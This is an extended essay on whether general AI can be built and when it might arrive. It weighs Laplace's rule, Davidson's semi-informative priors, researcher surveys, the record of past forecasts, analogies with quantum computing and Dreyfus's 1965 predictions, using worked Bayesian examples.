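Betz is just as critical of people who treat whatever nobody has shown to be possible as impossible. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its range for future sea levels entirely on climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. Nobody had shown that a higher sea level was possible, but nobody had ruled it out either, and readers could not tell this from the panel's range. Betz would therefore reject "general AI is impossible, because nobody has shown how to build it" as firmly as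 "general AI has a 50% chance, because researchers say so".

Katzav adds that a low probability can hide how little we know. We can give a low probability to a supervolcano erupting before 2100 because we know that such eruptions are rare. The evidence on whether the collapse of Antarctica's ice cliffs will add a lot to sea level by 2100 is thin, partly contradictory and likely to change, so a similar figure would obscure how much less we know about it. General AI is more like the ice cliffs than the volcano. A range of low probabilities does not solve the problem, he argues, because we don't know enough to say where the range should end.

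Katzav prefers a formal alternative called possibility theory. It gives each claim a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and several rival claims can all have degree 1 at once. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two degrees, not their sum. When new evidence e arrives, the possibility of a hypothesis h becomes

Π(h | e) = min(1, Π(e | h) / Π(e | not h))

Suppose h is "people can build a general AI" and e is "nobody has built one in 70 years". Seventy years of failure is fully possible whether or not h is true, so the fraction is 1/1 and h stays fully possible. That seems right, but the answer would be the same after 700 years unless somebody judged that so long a failure was less than fully possible for a buildable machine. The method avoids false precision because failure hardly changes its answer.

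In *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, Dethier (2023) objects that saying too little is also an error. If the evidence favours some outcomes over others, a list of possibilities leaves that information out. Such a list can also miss rare outcomes. If each run of a model has a 5% chance of producing some extreme result, it takes 14 runs to have an even chance of seeing it at least once, so someone who reports only what the runs showed may never mention it. Dethier allows that a scientist might reasonably give policymakers only possibilities in the end. He compares this to rounding, which does little harm at the end of a calculation but can ruin the answer if done at every step.

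But his best evidence does not apply to general AI. He points out that climate models since the 1970s have predicted well how temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and that scientists use probabilities from models to work out how much of past warming people caused. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting when machines will become generally intelligent. Katzav objects that we usually cannot tell what a model's successes and failures imply about its other predictions, and denies that he objects to models merely because they are simplified. His objection applies at least as strongly to models of AI progress.

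Katzav gives good reasons not to trust a single figure for general AI, but probabilities can also help us judge evidence. People often say that 70 years of failure show that the machine cannot be built. We can only check how strongly the failure supports that claim by asking how probable the failure would have been if the machine could be built. The answer will depend on assumptions, but working it out at least makes them explicit.

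### A letter in a desk

A search for a lost letter is the simplest case. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students to imagine that an assistant puts 80% of letters in a desk, with equal probability in each of its eight drawers, and leaves the other 20% somewhere else. The problem is to work out how probable it is that a letter is in the desk after you have opened seven drawers and not found it.

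The answer is easiest to see if we add two locked drawers to stand for "somewhere else". The letter is then equally likely to be in any of the ten drawers, and you can open eight of them. After seven empty drawers, three remain, and only one of them is in the real desk, so the probability that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 0.8 to 1/3. After i empty drawers, the probability is (8 − i)/(10 − i), the formula that the mathematics site Cut the Knot gives in *Diminishing Hopes*. It is 7/9 after one drawer and 2/3 after four.

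The chance that the letter is in the *next* drawer rises in the meantime, from 1/10 at the start to 1/6 after four empty drawers and 1/3 after seven. So it is reasonable to become less confident that the letter is in the desk while becoming more hopeful about the next drawer. Most people find this hard. In a first group of 61 students, nobody who had to give numbers for the desk got them right. When Falk and colleagues drew in the locked drawers for a second group, 18 of 54 did, but none of those 18 could then solve the same problem about a bus that might have stopped running for the night. Many students kept one of the probabilities fixed, apparently because they had learned that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones. Each empty drawer does affect the probabilities, because it rules out a place where the letter could have been.

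Falk and colleagues also describe an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has checked and picks one at random each time, so she learns less from her failures. After seven failures, the probability that the letter is in the desk is about 0.61, and her chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 10% to just under 8%.

AI research partly resembles both searches. Some ideas fail for good reasons, and nobody needs to try them again. Others fail because computers are too slow, as neural networks did for decades, and researchers have to go back to a drawer they had already opened. But the larger difference is that nobody knows how many drawers there are, so we cannot say how much of the search 70 years represents.

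### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of success when it is unknown. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the Sun except that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the Sun has some fixed chance p of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of another one tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations.

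To apply the rule to general AI, treat each year of research as one attempt. The field dates its beginning to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 there had been 70 attempts. If none of them produced a general AI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

This leaves about 12% for success within ten years. Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander used to estimate the wait for a new breakthrough, is nearly the same rule, so it gives a similar figure of 10/(10 + 70), or 12.5%.

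Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains that Laplace's rule makes early success too likely. It gives the first attempt a 1/2 probability of success. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have put the probability of general AI at 50% within one year and 91% within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year, and one can know that without knowing anything about computers. Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a new building will stand for only another month because it has stood for one, when we already know that most buildings last much longer.

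The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the 1956 forecast for the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%, and if it lasts two years, the forecast falls to 83%. Katzav has the same worry about climate science, where assigning equal probabilities to all values of a quantity gives different answers depending on which quantity one chooses. For general AI, the choice matters less now. After 70 years of failure, all three lengths give a forecast between 12% and 13% for the next ten years.

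### Giving "unbuildable" a share of the credence

Laplace's rule cannot tell us whether people can build a general AI, because it assumes that they can. It treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The probability that p is exactly 0 is then zero, so success is certain to come eventually. To ask whether a general AI can be built, we have to start by assigning some probability to its being impossible, as with the locked drawers in the desk example.

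Suppose that in 1956 someone put half their credence on "unbuildable" and half on "buildable", with Laplace's assumption about p if it is buildable. The probability of 70 failures is 1 if the machine is unbuildable. If it is buildable, the probability is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 70/71 = 1/71

The likelihood ratio is therefore 71 to 1 in favour of "unbuildable", which raises the credence in that hypothesis from 50% to 71/72, or about 99%. This seems to support the sceptic strongly.

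Now change only the assumption about how easy the machine is if it is buildable. Let the chance of success in the first year be 1 in 300, and let it decline gently with each failure, to 1 in 301, 1 in 302 and so on. The probability of 70 failures in a row is then

299/300 × 300/301 × … × 368/369 = 299/369 ≈ 0.81

The likelihood ratio is only 1/0.81, or about 1.23, and the credence in "unbuildable" rises from 50% to about 55%.

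| Chance of success in the first year, if buildable | Chance of 70 failures, if buildable | Credence in "unbuildable" after 70 failures | Overall chance of a general AI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.4% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 11% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 59% | 63% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 81% | 55% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 52% | 0.4% |

The same 70 years have such different effects because failure is evidence against "buildable" only to the extent that a buildable machine would have arrived by now. The failure so far is a great surprise to someone who thought in 1956 that the job would take a few years if it could be done at all, but almost no surprise to someone who expected it to take centuries. The 99% in the first row mostly reflects the mistake of expecting quick success.

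To allow for both views, one can start with 50% on "unbuildable", 25% on "buildable" with Laplace's assumption and 25% on "buildable" with 1 in 300. After 70 failures, the shares are about 71%, 0.5% and 29%. The failures nearly rule out the idea that general AI is easy to build, but slightly raise the probability that it is buildable but hard.

Many sceptics, including Floridi, believe that general AI is extraordinarily difficult, if it is possible at all. They should have expected 70 years without one whether or not it is possible, so they cannot count those years as much evidence against it. People who expected success within 20 years, as Herbert Simon did, should have lost the most confidence.

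The figures in the last column are low in every row, which is a reason for caution on the other side. In the top rows, where the machine is assumed to be easy to build, the failure so far has made "unbuildable" nearly certain. In the bottom rows, where it is assumed to be hard, success in any given ten years is unlikely even if the machine can be built. If half the credence starts on "unbuildable" and the rest follows this model, no choice of first-year chance gives more than about 2.3% for the next ten years. But the calculation uses only the fact that nobody has succeeded, so it would give the same result whether machines had learned nothing in 70 years or had come close.

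The online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter quotes a related model from 2012, in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon treat the arrival of AI as the toss of a weighted coin each year. If the chance of success were 10% a year, there would have been only a 0.3% chance of the 56 failures up to then. But an average wait of 200 years and one of two million years both fit those failures well, so the record hardly helps us choose between them.

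### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's 2021 report was the most thorough attempt to replace Laplace's assumption with a more sensible one. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on the risks of AI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost, which is a stricter standard than this report's definition of general AI. He asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had succeeded.

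Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report, describes the model as a series of attempts with a constant but unknown chance of success. Davidson's version has four inputs:

- the chance of success on the first attempt
- the date from which to count attempts
- what counts as one attempt
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast failure lowers one's hopes

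If the first chance is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance on the next attempt after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose that you begin with a chance of 1 in 100 a year and then see 50 years of failure. With one virtual success your estimate falls to 1 in 150. With 0.1 it plunges to 1 in 600, and with 10 it barely moves, to 1 in 105. Davidson thought the last two reactions unreasonable and preferred values between 0.5 and 1. (The calculations above use 1.)

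The chance assigned to the first year affects the answer most. Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He listed 11 great achievements of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. After cautiously allowing for the bias in a list of successes, he arrived at a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. Famous mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which are solved each year, gave a somewhat higher figure. Technologies that transform all of work and society are so rare that they suggested a ceiling of about 1 in 130. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, but called all of these arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

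When each calendar year counted as an attempt, 1 in 300 gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as an attempt. A field that doubles its total effort in ten years then makes about 70 attempts instead of ten. Because he expected the field to grow quickly, the chance by 2036 rose to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used to develop AI systems gave 15%.

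He then combined these versions into a central estimate. He gave an initial weight of 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights because no one had built AGI by 2020. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

Davidson concluded that past failure is a good reason to doubt that AGI is about to arrive, but that, whatever the other inputs, it cannot by itself push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% unless one believed from the outset that the project would take hundreds or thousands of years. He also tested the objection that people have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so the count of failures should start in 5000 BC. Giving every year equal weight cuts the forecast to about 0.2%. But technology hardly changed from one ancient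 year to the next, so those years deserve much less weight, and after that correction he thought the early start could not justify a figure below about 1%.

A constant chance of success is unrealistic, since inventions usually need several steps. Davidson therefore also simulated projects in which researchers had to complete a series of steps in order. The chance of finishing was much lower than in the simpler model in the early years, but within a factor of two of it after about 50 years. The gap narrowed because the number of remaining steps was left uncertain, so the next one could be the last.

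The same ignorance is the framework's greatest weakness, as Davidson acknowledged. He deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI and how fast they were improving. In 2021 this probably made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were obviously far from AGI. Assuming no AGI before the end of 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Someone who used only his method would therefore have become less confident in AGI by 2036 during five years in which AI improved enormously. His figures are a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about the machines, but by December 2026 people knew a great deal about them.

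### What AI researchers expect

Experts can take into account what Davidson left out. The median of 2047 comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Katja Grace and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined answers also gave a 10% chance by 2027. A similar survey one year earlier had put the median at 2060, so the expected date became 13 years earlier in a single year.

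The much later median of 2116 came from questions about when every occupation would be fully automatable. It too was earlier than in the previous survey, by 48 years. In both sets of questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the survey's wording doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the gap is due to economic deployment. A job consists largely of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

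The two medians are therefore inconsistent. A change of wording that should have made little difference moved the answer by most of a lifetime, perhaps because "occupation" made people think of everything a nurse or a judge does in a day, while "task" made them think of something short and well defined. Sarma and colleagues note that even with a single definition, the way the question is asked can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

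One would expect this kind of result from Betz's guru fallacy. The respondents know a lot about training neural networks, but that doesn't mean they have a settled opinion about 2047. Their answers still deserve some weight, since they are better placed than most people to notice an insuperable obstacle, and evidently few of them had. The survey is stronger evidence that general AI can be built than it is for any particular date.

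### The record of AI forecasts

We can test forecasters on smaller questions that have already been answered. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts about AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress. He had predicted that by the end of the year AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,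 and the best score had reached 94% by September.

This is evidence that informed people had been too cautious. But the forecasts covered only one 18-month period and were not independent, because a single speedup in progress would make nearly all of them too low at once. They were also forecasts of revenue and test scores, not of general intelligence. The record gives some reason to expect general AI sooner, but it doesn't show how much sooner.

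Some forecasters have changed their estimates a lot. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down a great deal. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given only an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast depends on that estimate being accurate and on the speed-up continuing.

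Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have been getting earlier for years. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. Forecasters who expect to choose an earlier date soon ought to choose it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction can be a sign that people are learning too slowly. But good forecasters who are repeatedly surprised can make the same kind of revisions, and we can't tell from the revisions alone which happened here.

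### Why it is hard to check the methods

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. We can check this after a few hundred days. The first arrival of general AI, if it ever happens, will be a single event. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

The forecasts that have been resolved are also a biased sample. As long as general AI does not exist, a forecast can be proved wrong only for being too early, as Simon's was in the 1980s. A history of failed predictions would therefore look much the same whether the machine was impossible to build or due next year. Todd's smaller questions avoid this bias because forecasters can err in either direction, but someone still has to judge what the answers imply about general AI.

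Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, because AI systems reach the top of the scale, and that test questions often turn up in the systems' training data. Few people have checked influential forecasting models that they didn't help build. Forecasts can also change what they predict. If investors believe that general AI is five years away, they may pay for the computers that bring it closer, while a frightened government might pass laws that delay it.

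Sarma and colleagues take some comfort in the fact that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They describe these methods as independent, which seems overstated, because survey respondents read about the models, modelers watch the markets, and everyone sees the same new AI systems. Katzav similarly argues that agreement among climate models may come from shared assumptions rather than extra evidence. The shift towards earlier dates does show that the news has been surprising, but it should count for much less than three separate discoveries would.

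### From when to whether

All of these forecasts are about when general AI will exist, but they also set a minimum, though no maximum, on how confident a forecaster should be that it can be built. General AI will exist by a given date only if people can build it, so a person's credence that it is buildable must be at least as high as their credence that it will exist by that date. Someone who gives a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 must be at least 35% confident that general AI is buildable. The respondents who gave an even chance by 2047 must be at least 50% confident.

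A low forecast for AGI's arrival does not put an upper limit on the probability that it is possible. Davidson gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, although he started with a weight of just 10% on its being impossible. Nearly all his doubt was about how long it would take. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on no deliberate slowdown. If governments did stop the work, AGI would arrive later or never, but it would be just as possible to build.

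The calculations about past failure make the two questions hard to separate. The person who began with half her credence on "unbuildable" and the rest on a machine with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 still has about 45% on "buildable" after 70 failures. But in her model, 29 of those 45 percentage points belong to cases in which the machine takes more than another 200 years. One could argue that a machine so far off is not buildable in any realistic time. Her credence in "unbuildable" would then be 84% instead of 55%, although her estimate of the chance of a general AI by any given date would be the same.

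## What would we expect to see if general AI could not be built?

Counting the years without success leaves out everything that AI systems learned to do in those years. Another argument starts from what they learned. If people cannot build a general AI, something must be stopping them, and it should already have held back the lesser machines they have built. The argument has four steps:

1. If general AI is unbuildable, some obstacle makes it so.
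2. That obstacle would leave traces in the AI systems that people do build.
3. The traces are missing.
4. So we should become less confident that general AI is unbuildable.

No one seems to have published the whole argument, but parts of it have been in print since the 1960s.

Step 1 is close to Deutsch's view that only a law of nature can make a task impossible. He adds that disputes about unbuilt machines have so far relied more on intuition than on science. But a machine can also be unbuildable because it costs too much or because nobody is clever enough to design it. Step 1 is true if "obstacle" also covers these practical causes. They may leave few traces, though, which weakens step 2.

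An early version of step 3 dates from 1963. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a collection of AI papers, wrote that nobody had ever produced evidence, an argument or a theorem to show an insurmountable hurdle between their programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, rewrote the passage for a fifteenth-century alchemist, who could have said the same about the search for the philosopher's stone. (His remark about climbing a tree to reach the moon comes from the same paper.)

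The parody is fair, because programs in 1963 played poor chess and proved theorems from school geometry, so nobody would have seen an obstacle that affects only more advanced programs. The failure to find an obstacle is evidence that none exists only if somebody has looked where it would appear.

Every AI system fails at something, so we also need to know what evidence of a general obstacle would look like. Deutsch describes two ways to explain why a perpetual motion machine fails: its axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, or the machine would violate the conservation of energy. Both explanations are true, but an inventor who knew only about the axle might waste years adjusting it. If there were a general obstacle to general AI, machines of very different designs should all fail at the same point, and keep failing there after their builders had fixed each particular fault.

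### If large quantum computers were impossible

Physicists and computer scientists have had a similar dispute about quantum computers, which use quantum states to process information. A large one could run Shor's algorithm, which factors huge numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Reasons to believe II*, accepts that such machines may be impossible for some fundamental reason. He thinks this would be more interesting than success, because it would overturn our basic ideas about the physical world. In *PHYS771 Lecture 14*, he calls a machine that could factor 10,000-digit numbers "the relatively boring outcome".

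In a talk called *So You Think Quantum Computing Is Bunk?*, Aaronson used the same method for quantum computers that this section uses for general AI. He assumed for the sake of argument that large quantum computers are impossible, asked how physics would have to change to make them so, and pointed out that existing experiments seem to rule out many of those changes.

Aaronson also asked sceptics to say where quantum mechanics stops working, by drawing a line between the quantum states that experimenters have already produced and the states that Shor's algorithm needs. Experimenters could then try to produce states beyond the line, and if they succeeded, the sceptics could draw a new one. No sceptic had taken up the challenge when he wrote, and he thought this was because such a line is very hard to draw. Combining the states already observed in a few natural ways soon gives all possible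 quantum states.

People who doubt general AI could take up the same challenge by naming a task that no machine will do. But the comparison is limited, because a fundamental barrier to quantum computing would contradict quantum mechanics, a very successful theory. Quantum mechanics implies that a large quantum computer would work if its parts were accurate enough. According to the threshold theorem, the computer can correct its own errors and run for as long as necessary, provided that the error rate stays below a fixed limit. By contrast, no theory of intelligence identifies which programs would be generally intelligent, so physicists would have nothing to explain if all of them fell short.

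Even quantum computers might fail for mundane reasons. A reader's comment under Aaronson's *Zork’s bloogorithm* quotes him as conceding that they may never be built even if physics needs no substantial rewriting. He also warns against reading much into a delay. In Samuel Johnson's *Rasselas* (1759), a character correctly explains why people should be able to build flying machines, but falls into a lake when he tests one. The Wrights flew 144 years after the book was published.

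### Three barriers and what each predicts

Barak's *The different forms of quantum computing skepticism* sorts doubts about quantum computers by describing the world in which each would be correct. One can do the same for general AI. Three barriers come up most often: thought might not be computable, it might be impossible to get enough data to teach a machine, or building one might cost too much.

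Suppose thought depends on a process that no algorithm can reproduce, as Penrose believes. Computers would then fail at every task that needed this process, and more data or faster chips would not help. Progress would have stopped early if ordinary conversation needed it, but if only the rarest mathematical insights did, computers could come to do almost everything else before progress stopped. Finding this barrier, unlike the other two, would be a discovery about physics, as finding a barrier to quantum computers would be.

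If data were the barrier, machines would do well on problems for which people had left millions of examples and badly on problems unlike any of those. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that the language model GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. GPT-3 learned inefficiently by comparison, but data would be a barrier only if it ran out before the machine had learned enough. Patel's *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented believer and sceptic, opens with the sceptic's warning that good language data would run out the following year.

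The data barrier should be weakest in fields where a machine can make its own data. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won, and a computer can check its own proofs. A computer can't check in the same way whether a peace treaty will last. So if a lack of data is the barrier, machines should keep improving at chess and mathematics long after they stall at diplomacy.

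The amount of computation required is a more gradual barrier. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, describes an example he thought of while reading Dreyfus. A soap bubble takes the shape with the smallest surface without calculating anything, whereas a computer may need a lot of arithmetic to find that shape. If the brain produces intelligence as the bubble produces its shape, a computer might need an enormous amount of calculation to match what the brain does without any. By the end of the article, Topper rejects this argument, partly because he is no longer sure what it means for a bubble not to compute.

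Cost alone could also prevent general AI from being built. Suppose a system costs a million dollars and makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks, and each halving of the error rate multiplies the cost by ten. Ten halvings would reduce the error rate to about 0.01%, but the system would then cost $10 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year. Researchers would see steady progress until nobody could pay for more, so they would notice the barrier in prices before they noticed it in test scores.

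| Barrier | Where progress would stall | Would skill carry over to new problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Thought is not computable | At every task that needs the missing process, whatever the budget | Only to problems that don't need that process |
| Not enough data | Where examples are rare and machines cannot check their own answers | Poorly, and worse the less a problem resembles the examples |
| Cost out of reach | Nowhere sharply, but each improvement would cost far more than the last | Yes, until the money ran out |

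Any of the three could stop AI early or late. Other obstacles would show up only near the end. Patel once asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, what would be to blame if the economic value of language models proved disappointing. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Sutskever thought this unlikely but named reliability, because people would still have to double-check everything. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It would look excellent on short tests but still be unable to run a project by itself.

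If people lacked the ingenuity to build general AI, we would see less evidence of that than of any other obstacle. Researchers would keep having good ideas until they ran out, and until then their record would look the same as that of a field about to succeed.

### What Dreyfus predicted in 1965

If sceptics write down in advance what machines will be unable to do, we can test their claim without guessing what it implies. Dreyfus did this more carefully than anyone else in the early years of AI. He thought that people rely on three abilities that digital computers lack: using things at the edge of their attention, telling what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and tolerating ambiguity. For example, a chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts calculating.

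From this Dreyfus worked out which tasks computers could do. They would manage those with explicit rules and few possibilities, such as checkers or reading a typed page. They would make only a little progress on chess and go, which have explicit rules but far too many possible moves to search. They would make no progress on tasks that depend on context, such as translating ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted patterns. He concluded that "the boundary is near", disagreeing with the RAND researcher Paul Armer, who had written that even if there was an upper limit for machines, nothing suggested that it was close.

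At first, events favoured Dreyfus. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. By 1965 the best-known chess program, which Simon had helped to write, had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh call Dreyfus's analysis astonishingly prescient for its time and fault him mainly for making his predictions too extreme.

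| Task | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers, reading typed pages | Success | Success |
| Chess and go | Slight progress | Machines beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best go players in 2016 |
| Translation that depends on context | Failure | Machines translate everyday text routinely |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Failure | Neural networks learned to do it in the 2010s |

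In 1967 Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, lost a chess game to a program by Richard Greenblatt, as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) recounts. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" and a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus". Much later the philosopher Daniel Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess because they have no intuition. *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)* quotes the interview. Dreyfus afterwards denied having claimed that any achievement of AI was impossible, but Armstrong and his co-authors rightly judge him by what he wrote in 1965.

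Success at chess alone doesn't refute the idea that AI is limited to a low level of ability. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not adapt to a new strategy during a game or do anything besides play chess, according to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*. Dreyfus had suggested that a human player who chose the promising lines and left a machine to calculate them would be formidable, and Kasparov introduced this kind of chess in 1998.

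Translation and pattern recognition are more damaging to Dreyfus's case, because he had said that no program for digital computers would work in those fields. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four fields in which Dreyfus had found AI stagnating, and judged that neural networks outperformed humans in all of them except problem solving. That judgment may be generous about translation, but Dreyfus was clearly wrong that no program would work.

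Dreyfus allowed that AI could progress, but he thought it would need an entirely different kind of computer. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a machine that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This is a fair description of a neural network, but engineers run neural networks on digital computers, so what Dreyfus took for a limit of the machine was a limit of programs that follow explicit rules. The alchemists he compared to AI researchers were also limited by their method. Chemistry can never turn lead into gold, but, as Dreyfus observed, physicists eventually did it by changing the nucleus.

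### A worked example

How much should wide progress change someone's mind? I use "wide progress" to mean that a single family of systems gets much better at many kinds of intellectual work, including some that nobody specially designed it to do.

 AI systems of the mid-2020s write software, translate and prove theorems, so suppose for now that this description fits them.

Someone might start with a credence of 50% that general AI is buildable, 30% that a low barrier stops machines early, and 20% that a high barrier stops them just short of generality. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. She thinks that wide progress by now had a probability of 0.6 if general AI is buildable, since it could easily have taken longer. She gives it only 0.05 if there is a low barrier, which would almost have ruled it out, and 0.6 if there is a high barrier, which would not have got in the way yet.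 Multiplying each starting credence by the matching probability and dividing by the total, 0.435, gives her new credences of about 69%, 3% and 28%.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of wide progress | Prior × probability | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildable | 50% | 0.6 | 0.300 | 69% |
| Low barrier | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 3% |
| High barrier | 20% | 0.6 | 0.120 | 28% |

The progress nearly rules out the low barrier, but the odds of "buildable" against "blocked near the end" remain 5 to 2. More evidence of the same kind would raise her credence in "buildable" only slightly, to at most 5/7, or about 71%.

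To get further, she needs an observation that is more likely under one of the two remaining hypotheses than the other. One example is whether, over the next few years, machines become good at long, open-ended work that can't be checked quickly. She might put the probability of this at 70% if general AI is buildable, 20% if there is a high barrier, and practically 0% if there is a low one. Her credence that general AI is buildable would then rise from 69% to about 90% if machines succeeded, and fall to about 45% if they didn't.

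A popular version of the argument has the same flaw. In *This Aged Well*, Shapira replies to people who see recent progress as one more small step on a journey of a hundred or a thousand years. He says that ten or twelve years earlier he could have listed things AI definitely couldn't do, such as drawing a picture from a description, but "We no longer can easily name what the AI can't do." That is a good reason to give up the low barrier, but a high barrier may be hard to name simply because nobody has reached it.

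### Hindsight, double counting and moving barriers

The result in the example depends mostly on the figure of 0.05, which she chose after seeing what happened. Someone asked in 2010 might have said that machines could imitate a great many skills even with a low barrier, and might have given wide progress a probability of 0.3. The same calculation then gives 59% for "buildable", 18% for the low barrier and 24% for the high one. The conclusion still holds, but it is much weaker.

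Forecasts written down beforehand are the best protection against hindsight bias. Dreyfus's paper justifies a low probability for his version of the barrier, because he explicitly predicted that translation and pattern recognition would fail, and machines now do both. Pinker was more cautious in 2022. He doubted that larger language models would stop making silly blunders, and he expected "better and better gadgets", each suited to its own goal, instead of one general machine. Aaronson replied with a list of questions that would be settled by 2030, such as whether the models could reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves and produce original mathematical proofs. The models had produced such proofs by 2026, and because Aaronson made his list in advance, he could not have chosen the test to suit the result.

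Sceptics do not deserve credit for every forecast that comes true. A reader's comment under *AI prediction case study 2* describes a machine learning exercise in which 75% of the items belonged to class A. A program that always answered "A" would be right 75% of the time without having learned anything. Someone who always says "no" when asked whether a machine will soon do something will have a good record for the same reason. Armstrong replies that Dreyfus also gave correct reasons for his forecasts. A correct forecast is evidence of a barrier to general AI only if people who believe general AI is possible would have rejected it.

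Another mistake is to count related successes as if they were independent. Suppose each of ten test results has a probability of 0.6 if general AI is buildable and 0.5 if there is a high barrier. Each result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the ten ratios gives about 6.2, which would raise odds of 5 to 2 to more than 15 to 1. But if all ten results come from one advance in training, they are closer to a single observation, and the odds should rise only to 3 to 1. The same caution applies when one kind of neural network succeeds at translation, programming and law.

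Some sceptics propose a new barrier each time a machine crosses the last one. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov did something like this with quantum computers. Aaronson writes in *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov* that Dyakonov concluded only that it was an open question whether people could build large ones, then argued that they would not be good for much anyway.

Moving the barrier is partly reasonable. In the worked example, the high barrier rises from 20% to 28% because it must take some of the credence that the low barrier loses, but the total for "unbuildable" falls from 50% to 31%. A sceptic who began with the same figures and still gives "unbuildable" 50% has moved all her doubt to the high barrier without justification. She could consistently stay at 50% only if she had put all of it on the high barrier from the start, and then she should never have cited the failures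 of early AI as evidence.

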